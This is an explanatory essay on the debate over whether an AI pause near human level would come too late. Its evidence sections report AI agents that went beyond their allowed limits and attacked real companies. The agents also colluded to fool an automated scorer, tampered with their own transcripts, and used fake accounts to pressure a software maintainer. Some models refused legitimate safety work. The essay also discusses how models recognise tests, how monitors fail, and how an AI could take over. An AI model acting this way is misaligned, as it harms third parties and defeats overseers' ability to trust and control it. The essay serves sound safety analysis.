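# The objection that a pause near human-level AI would come too late and be too short

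## The dispute over when to stop AI development

A pause in AI development is a halt, by law or agreement, in building more capable AI systems. People could keep using existing ones. By late 2026 many researchers, some heads of AI companies and more than a thousand of those companies' employees wanted some kind of slowdown, or at least the means to impose one, because they feared that AI would improve faster than anyone could learn to control it. They disagree about when development should stop. Some want to continue until AI is about as capable as skilled people, then stop and use those systems to work on the remaining safety problems. Others, chiefly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, think that a pause at that point would come too late and be too short, so they want development to stop well before AI reaches that level.

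### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour what its developers intend, including when nobody can check. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. Developers train a very large network on data and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing its aims directly, and they only partly understand how the resulting system works. This training acts on behaviour that somebody can observe and score, so it is unclear whether the good behaviour would continue once the AI's work became too advanced for anyone to judge.

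The question is hardest to answer if the AI is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims from its developers while working toward them. A scheming AI acts like an aligned one while it is being watched. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the institute's position, compares testing an AI under observation to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game, when the candidate knows they are being watched, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

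Human-level AI here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Top-expert-level AI matches or beats the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed forecasts of AI, calls this top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. One of its researchers, Lifland (2026), describes it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* as AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than any human at all intellectual tasks.

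Authors draw these boundaries in different places, and real systems fit them badly because the same system can be far better than people at one skill and worse at another. So two people who agree to stop "at human level" may have different machines in mind. It is also unclear how far AI still is from human level. Shengjia Zhao was one of the 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Zhao wrote that the leading labs have nearly reached AI that outperforms the most capable humans by almost any measure of intelligence.

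Automated AI research is AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human help. It matters here because it could make the step from human level to superintelligence short. At present, people set much of the pace because they think of ideas, write or check code, run experiments and interpret the results. If AI takes over all of that work, a developer can run a great many copies of its AI researcher day and night, each working faster than a person. The better system they produce then carries out the next round of research. Each round may therefore take less time than the last, until something else, such as the supply of computing power for experiments, sets the limit. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement (RSI).

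Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses "full RSI" for the extreme case in which models build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. *Pacing the Frontier* likewise says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

People disagree about how quickly AI would go from human-level to superhuman. MIRI cites the board game Go, where AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. Critics answer that Go is unusual, and that in chess, essay writing and programming, AI took much longer to go from competent to better than the best people. None of these cases involved AI doing the research that improved it, so they are poor evidence for either side.

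### Two places to stop

An early halt would stop AI capabilities well below human level, while a late pause would let them grow to about human or top-expert level before stopping them.

Waiting to pause until AI is near human level is appealing because more capable AI can help more with safety research, and researchers would be studying systems close to the ones they are worried about. If governments will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, it also seems sensible to save it for when it matters most. People who hold this view usually add that AI is unlikely to be catastrophically dangerous before then.

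The AI Futures Project labels the main options by letter, and *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) briefly describes each. Plan A, the project's own proposal, is a deal between the United States and China under which AI would advance slowly to the level of top experts, pause there, and reach superintelligence around 2040. Plan S would halt the growth of AI capabilities now. Under Plan C, also called "burning the lead", the leading developer would use its head start over rivals to do safety work just before superintelligence.

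Plans A and C both involve a late pause, but of very different lengths. Plan C relies on a company's head start, which may be only months. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project hopes that a treaty would allow a pause of years. Lifland thinks many years are needed, far more than the American lead over China could provide. An objection that defeats Plan C may therefore be much weaker against Plan A.

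### The objection in steps

The case against a late pause combines several claims that its defenders often make together:

1. Systems near human level may already scheme, or may already be beyond their developers' control.
2. Alignment needs many years of serial research.
3. Help from AI cannot safely replace those years.
4. A pause begun that late will be short.
5. Therefore the line must sit well below human level.

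Serial research time, the subject of premise 2, is the calendar time needed for research steps that must be done one after another, even if more researchers are available.

Two arguments support this conclusion, and one of them rests on Premise 1 alone. If a system near human level may deceive its developers or escape them, then a plan to stop at that level is a plan to stop after the danger has arrived. Neither a longer pause nor an easier alignment problem would fix this, because the harm could come before the research was done. Premise 1 does not concern politics or the pace of research, and it could be true even if all the other premises were false.

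Premises 2, 3 and 4 form the other argument, and they need each other. Let *S* be the years of serial research that alignment still requires when the pause begins, if people work alone. Let *k* be the factor by which trustworthy AI help speeds up that research, and *T* the length of the pause in years. The pause is long enough if

*T* ≥ *S* / *k*.

In a hypothetical case where the research would take 20 years without AI help (*S* = 20) and AI makes it four times as fast (*k* = 4), a five-year pause (*T* = 5) is enough. If nobody can trust the AI's contributions, *k* is 1 and the same pause is fifteen years too short. Defenders of the objection think that *S* is large, *k* is close to 1 and *T* is small. Their argument depends on all three claims. If the research were short or AI could speed it up enough, a short pause would do, and if a late pause could last for decades, the slowness of the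 research would be no reason to begin sooner.

The premises are separate claims, but evidence for one can bear on another. Signs of scheming in present systems directly support premise 1, and they also support premise 3, because a scheming AI is a bad research assistant. The expected length of a pause depends mostly on governments, rivals and money, so a person can be pessimistic about alignment and hopeful about treaties, or the reverse.

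The second argument also has a gap. Premises 2 to 4 show at most that a late pause would fail. They support an early halt only if it would last long enough, or at least leave the world better placed when it ended, which is not obvious. Governments that lose patience with a late pause after five years might lose patience with an early one just as fast. According to Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project declined to recommend Plan S for a similar reason, because its researchers expect that an agreement to stand still would be unstable. The argument from premise 1 does not have this gap, although it leaves open how far below human level the danger begins.

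### From "the brink" to Plan A

Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, had already written much of this in a 2022 post. MIRI's outlook was bleak that year. On 1 April, one of its founders announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

Soares was arguing against people who worked on making AI more capable and defended this on safety grounds. He imagines a conscientious researcher who says that alignment is hard to study without an artificial mind to look at and promises to pause "when we get to the brink". Soares doubts that much time would be left by then. He says that several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, and that the field seems set to publish most of the critical insights before it thinks of keeping them secret. He adds that computer security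 is poor everywhere and that excited people will persuade themselves it is fine to go on.

The imagined researcher then concedes that few calendar years may remain once AI is near human level, but argues that there will be many researcher-years, because the best minds of the day will turn to alignment once they face a misaligned AI. Soares answers that some of the work must be done in sequence, so more researchers cannot speed it up. The debate has changed little since. The main difference is that defenders of a late pause now expect the extra researchers to be AIs, in far larger numbers than the human scientists Soares's researcher expected.

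In September 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI founder who had written the April Fool's post, made MIRI's wider case to the general public in the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Two months later, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that capped the size of training runs and banned some kinds of AI research, while people could keep using current, safe AI applications. The researchers conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. Lifland links to this draft as the example of Plan S.

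In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its alternative, Plan A, in *AI 2040*. The project recommends Plan A but does not predict it, and expects superintelligence to arrive in 2030 unless the two governments act decisively. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AI capabilities would stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses, and that these AIs would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique by the research group Forethought, describes the plan as a deal to pause software progress "at the brink of the intelligence explosion". Soares's imagined researcher promises a similar pause, but Plan A would back it with a treaty and inspectors.

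In a response that Mowshowitz reprints, Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, and said that he and its authors agree on quite a lot. He still doubts that it would work as written, because he thinks people working with AIs on alignment are "likely to converge on wrong answers". He sees value in trying it because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

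### Who holds which view

Pessimists here are those who expect present methods to fail to align superintelligence and so want an early halt, mainly Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleagues at MIRI. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet over the summer and hacked other companies, which bears on premise 1.

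Some people outside MIRI also argue for an early halt. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) calls for an immediate prohibition, without waiting for "another warning shot". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. The driver has no idea where the edge is, so he has to stop the car rather than just slow down. This argument assumes only that we don't know where the danger starts, so Häggström does not have to show that any particular system is already dangerous.

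The moderates, who include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, think that alignment is hard but solvable with some years of slowdown and help from AI. Introducing a July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that he thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the group's message as saying that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to hold only until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, so neither camp proposes giving up superintelligence forever.

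Amodei fits neither description well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, but in a second essay he rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Lifland welcomes the idea but estimates that it would delay top-expert-level AI by less than half a year. Some people think superintelligence is not coming soon, see no reason to slow down for it, and reject the question that divides the two camps.

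The camps moved closer still in the autumn of 2026. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long disputed parts of MIRI's case, said in November that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that he called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. On 1 December Lifland wrote that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S. On that view, the moderates would also stop now if they could. They still disagree with MIRI about whether, once a treaty is in force, capabilities should start to rise again toward top-expert level while alignment is unsolved.

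## Whether systems near human level can already scheme or escape control

When Soares wrote about the researcher who promises to stop at the brink, nobody could check whether an AI near human level would deceive its developers or get out of their control, but there is now some evidence. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line) had broken into the computers of real organisations. Outside investigators read much of what OpenAI's agents wrote while they did it. These cases are strong evidence that systems still short of human level in some respects can get out of control, but much weaker evidence that such systems scheme.

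### Why human level is not a safe place to stop

Because AI abilities are so uneven, a system does not need to reach human level at everything to escape its developers. It needs to find and exploit software flaws, and to keep going for long enough before somebody notices. In July 2026, agents running on two models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using GPT-5.6 Sol to help them read the evidence. It made mistakes that they thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would mostly have avoided. A pause that began only once GPT-5.6 Sol matched a human researcher would therefore have come too late to prevent the attack.

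One AI with the skill of a good hacker would be no more of a threat to the world than the hacker is. But a developer can run many fast copies of a model, and people who want a late pause are counting on this. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo imagines a billion human-level AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, and finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years. He assumes that they are aligned. If they were not, their numbers and speed would work against the developers, even if each copy was no cleverer than a person.

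A scheming model that can tell a test from real use will pass the test, which could weaken any plan to test each new model and stop when one behaves badly. Suppose a scheming model recognises a test with probability *q*, passes whenever it recognises one and fails whenever it does not, while an aligned model always passes. Each passed test then multiplies the odds that the model is scheming by *q*. If *q* is 0.5, ten passes in a row cut those odds about a thousandfold. If *q* is 0.99, they cut them by only about a tenth. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because this calculation treats the tests as independent, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

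A model can also do harm before the public has heard of it, since developers train, test and use new models internally first. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule that stopped development once a product on sale reached human level would not have covered that model.

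All this shows only that the danger could begin below human level. Unevenness can also work in the developers' favour, because a system that matches the best experts at alignment research might still be bad at the planning and secrecy that a lasting escape requires. To be dangerous, a system must also be disposed to use its abilities against its developers' wishes. Whether real systems have that disposition is an empirical question.

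### Recklessness and scheming

An AI might cross its developers' limits because it is reckless or because it is scheming. A reckless AI pursues its assigned task without enough concern for the damage it causes along the way. Scheming requires the AI to have aims of its own that outlast any particular task.

A late pause has a better chance against recklessness than against scheming. A reckless system tends to misbehave whenever it gets a task that is hard to complete honestly, so developers can provoke the behaviour, measure it and train against it. The same training might only teach a scheming system to be more careful. But a reckless system can still get out of control, and its lack of a long-term plan doesn't make the harm to its victims any less serious.

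In practice it is hard to sort cases under these headings, because a reckless system may also lie if lying helps with the task. It is useful to ask whom the AI tried to deceive, what the deception was meant to achieve, and whether the AI would have had any reason to continue it once the task was over.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and while doing so they found that they could leave messages for one another.

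Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents wrote and did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. The attacking agents got into several private databases and repositories.

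Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. When the investigators had an AI system sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

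This was mostly reckless pursuit of a task, since the agents were pursuing a passing score and went as far as a real company's servers to get it. Some of their behavior fits that description less well. Several volunteered for experiments that would help the other agents but would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks, and agents with little time left came under pressure to do the same. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. An agent pursuing only its own score would not have behaved like this. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but the investigators had no mandate to find out.

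The agents generally knew they were out of bounds. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because that would be social engineering (tricking a person into granting access). None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

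The evidence on deception matters most for the premise. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. The false entries that investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. In their written reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and hardly ever mentioned fooling people. The clearest attempts to mislead people involved Hugging Face, where agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files. This behavior is different from hiding long-term aims from developers. But the scorer the agents imagined and OpenAI's human reviewers would have relied on the same records, so a method that fooled one might have fooled the other.

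The days before the attack are at least as worrying as the attack. Agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June, but OpenAI noticed trouble only after their activity caused an outage on 4 July. It investigated, fixed the flaw, wiped the agents' messages and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By the next evening new agents were exchanging messages again, and by 13 July agents had regained administrator access. Hugging Face shut the agents out that day, although many had already stopped running on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them.

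The investigation supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. They could not question the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things under other circumstances, the question most relevant to scheming.

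Cotra drew a darker conclusion than the joint investigation did. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover she has in mind, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, weaken the systems meant to catch them and gradually gain control of the company's research. She expects agents to be capable of the first step by about early 2027. A reader of her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This fits the July evidence better, but it doesn't refute Cotra's point, which is about what such agents could do if they put the same effort into deceiving people, and nothing in July suggests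 that they lacked the ability to try.

### Whether Claude knew that its targets were real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that are easier to study because each involved a single copy of the company's model Claude working alone. They occurred during seven runs of hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it attacked real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most users of the Python programming language install software. Fifteen machines installed it, and Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One machine leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's database.

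Mythos 5 wrote throughout the run that the internet around it was simulated. If it sincerely believed this, the incident was closer to an accident than to misconduct, which is roughly how Anthropic first described it. The company changed its view after later experiments, in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps.

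The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, and added signs that its surroundings were real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. It gave up the original route only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped it in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

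Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that Claude read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on. It found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. However, Mythos 5 admitted to possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers said that its operators would not see them, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but it is a small example of a model giving its overseers different answers from those it writes in private.

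The other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

Such serious cases also seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as bad. But most of those runs probably involved no comparable temptation, and AI systems did most of the checking. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, though it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

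The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July, this time without any misconfiguration. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its testers deliberately give models access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters to learn what the models can do. They ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of those runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, which leaves only one in the other models' 79 runs.

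The most serious case involved deceiving a person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and replayed it. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were simulated. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although Mythos 5 was the worst.

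This finding is evidence against the hope that smarter models will avoid doing harm just because they are better at recognizing it. Mythos 5 could already work out that the attack would do harm, and it attacked anyway. But the model was lying to a stranger to finish an exercise, and nobody has shown that it was hiding aims of its own from Anthropic.

### Tests aimed at scheming itself

The best-known attempt to train models not to scheme is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception. Schoen and colleagues taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. They then used 26 evaluations unlike the training to test for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters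 to its task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

That is a large improvement, but the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models detecting tests better, which corresponds to a higher *q* in the calculation above, but the researchers could not determine how much. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a covert action in a short test is only a proxy for a long-term plan.

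Souly, Kirk and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when given the role of coding assistants at an AI company. They found no confirmed case, although two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety-related work. Such sabotage would ruin a late pause, so the result is somewhat reassuring, but less so if the models could tell they were being tested. Those two Claude models are also several generations behind Mythos 5.

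Ordinary cheating, by contrast, is common. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. There is therefore plenty of evidence of recklessness across the industry, but so far no confirmed case of a deployed model pursuing a hidden long-term aim. Pessimists can rightly reply that we would see the same record if a model were scheming successfully. We would also see it if no model were scheming, so the record does not support either view.

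### Whether newer models behave better

If training is steadily removing this behaviour, a late pause might begin with safer systems than those of 2026. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has also generally become less common in Anthropic's released models, and it fell further when researchers added more alignment training.

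Newer Claude models also attacked less in the AISI replay, but they said more often that they were in a test, which makes the result hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic's own simulation has the same weakness, because the newer models took harmful actions there only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows whether they would have taken the same actions in a real environment.

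Misbehaviour also varies a great deal between models. According to figures from Constellation Research and Anthropic, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs of AISI's hacking challenge, while the other models together did so in about 1% of theirs. This suggests that capable models need not behave this way, although some of the other models may have been worse at hacking. The figures are less reassuring about the industry as a whole, because the least careful developer might be the one that causes a disaster. A low rate of reckless behaviour also does not show that scheming is rare, since a scheming model would have good reason to behave well where it might get caught.

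For a pause, it matters most whether good behaviour carries over to situations that training never covered. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found a case where it did. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different from acting under temptation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

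In the same study, training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, made a broader claim in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some kinds of training do carry over, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict which ones will.

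Mythos 5 did markedly worse than other Claude models on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, and Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected anything so severe. The company later searched the training data and could not find a single cause. Average improvement from one generation to the next would not have protected anyone from this model.

### Whether security could hold anyway

Moderates can accept most of this evidence and still favour a late pause. They argue that a system does not have to be trustworthy if its developers can contain it. On this view, strong security and constant monitoring could keep even a scheming top-expert-level AI from doing serious damage while people studied it and used its work. The early stages of Plan A depend on this kind of containment.

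The incidents partly support the reply, because they happened under conditions that no careful person would choose for a dangerous system. AISI had enabled internet access and disabled safety filters. Anthropic's models were online by mistake, and the company believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. When Anthropic checked its newer monitors against the incidents, the ones that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. A reader of Cotra's post reasonably asked why OpenAI had not just disconnected the machines from the internet.

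People also have advantages over an AI that they hold in a data centre. They own the hardware and can read what the AI writes. They can also copy it and put it in the same situation hundreds of times to see what it does, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Nobody can test a human spy this way. A system at top-expert level, unlike a superintelligence, is also by definition not far beyond the people who designed its containment, at least in any one skill.

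Pessimists answer that containment must hold every time and at every company, because one developer's excellent security does not help if another is careless, and a system that escapes may be impossible to recall. Even a small risk adds up when many developers run it for years. To take invented numbers, if twelve companies each had a 1% chance per year of letting a dangerous system out, the chance of at least one escape within five years would be about 45% (1 − 0.99^60).

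This calculation leaves out what happens after a breach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access within days, and AISI found no real-world harm from its incident. Moderates can fairly say that most breaches will be survivable and that developers will learn something from each one. The main concern is a breach that nobody can reverse, which must be less likely than a breach in general. How much less likely depends on how well an escaped AI can hide, copy itself and acquire resources, and these abilities improve along with the rest. A company could test its defences against weaker models first, but the important test is against the first model able to defeat them, and nobody can run that test safely in advance.

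Incidents in 2026 give little reason to expect security to hold every time. OpenAI found agents abusing an internal system and closed the hole, but within about a day of restarting, new agents were abusing the same system. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, so the company paused training of its most capable models until October. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident entirely. No group of people can read everything that thousands of agents write, so other AIs will have to do much of the monitoring. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that plainly malicious behaviour was malicious.

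Most of the failures above had ordinary causes, such as a wrong setting or a shared system that did not keep its users apart, and engineers know how to fix those. But they would need to fix them everywhere before the first dangerous model finished training, and then keep them fixed under commercial pressure. A long pause at that stage would make this harder, because the containment would have to last for all the years spent on alignment research.

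## Why alignment research may need years that cannot be compressed

How long containment must hold depends on how long the research takes. Soares answered the researcher who promised to stop at the brink by arguing that adding people can shorten only part of that research. In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can split 900 of those into five-year pieces, so 180 of them could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that can proceed in parallel, but hiring more people won't finish any of them sooner.

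Suppose the AI is 26 years away, and a project could complete all 900 parallel person-years of work but would bring the AI two years closer. In the toy model, alignment would then not be finished in time, because the serial pieces need 25 years and only 24 would be left. Soares thinks that people who say their work advances alignment more than capabilities are using up scarce calendar time on work that was not the bottleneck.

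The result depends on the time left being close to the time the serial work needs. With 40 years to go, losing two years would make no difference, and with ten years to go, the serial work would be unfinished either way. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so in practice losing a year reduces the probability of finishing in time. One commenter asked Soares by how much, and offered a guess about a different period, between people understanding roughly how advanced AI will work and that AI becoming strongly superintelligent. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future, and that building systems close to the limit of what is possible might help lengthen it. On that view, some capability work adds time when it is most valuable. Soares's post contains no comparable estimate.

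### Which steps have to wait for one another

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying how an existing AI behaves and thinks. With good tools for looking inside it, many people could each examine a different part and pool their findings. His examples of serial work come from theoretical research. He thinks researchers still lack the right concepts for describing minds and goals, and that finding them takes someone years of thought, just as Einstein needed years to reach general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck needed years to rebuild algebraic geometry.

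Sometimes a problem takes more than one generation of researchers. Soares thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, until newcomers arrive who have learned the old framework well enough to see its faults and are young enough to give it up. Training people must then also happen in sequence, because each generation can't start until the last one has something to teach. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares doubts that a field of any size could get through them in five years.

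The idea is older than his post. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* that safe AI ("friendly AI", or FAI) would take more mathematics and insight, while people could cobble together an unsafe one from many pieces with a lot of computing power. He concluded that slow economic growth was good news because it gave the slower safety research more time. In the discussion, a defender of the argument put the odds that safe AI involves such hard-to-divide problems at between 2:1 and 4:1. In 2020, someone who found the claim intuitive but could not find an article explaining it asked for one in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* One answer pointed to the 2013 essay.

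The evidence has not improved much since. Most of it is famous episodes from mathematics and physics, which people tend to tell as stories about a lone thinker. A reader of Soares's second post on the subject thought collaborators had greatly helped both Einstein and Grothendieck. Another reader claimed, from personal observation and without data, that demanding new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature, and could think of no case where anyone had sped one up.

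Engineering seems easier to divide among many people, as the pace of technical progress in wartime suggests. When a commenter raised this, the reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that a great many engineers could help once somebody works that out. That reply is fair if alignment first needs a theory of how to do it. If trial and error on successive models is enough, most of the work is already engineering, and the historical comparisons with Einstein don't apply.

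Large projects provide examples for both sides. Successes such as the Apollo programme are easy to remember, but one commenter listed similarly ambitious efforts that produced far less than their founders hoped, including the American "war on cancer" and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The person who chose to feature the post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, asked for historians to check whether the distinction between serial and parallel work fits a list of important discoveries. Nobody in the debate has pointed to such a study.

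Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a better reason to believe that some research time is hard to shorten. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In AI research, training runs contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner unless the chips themselves are faster. Researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating one another's work.

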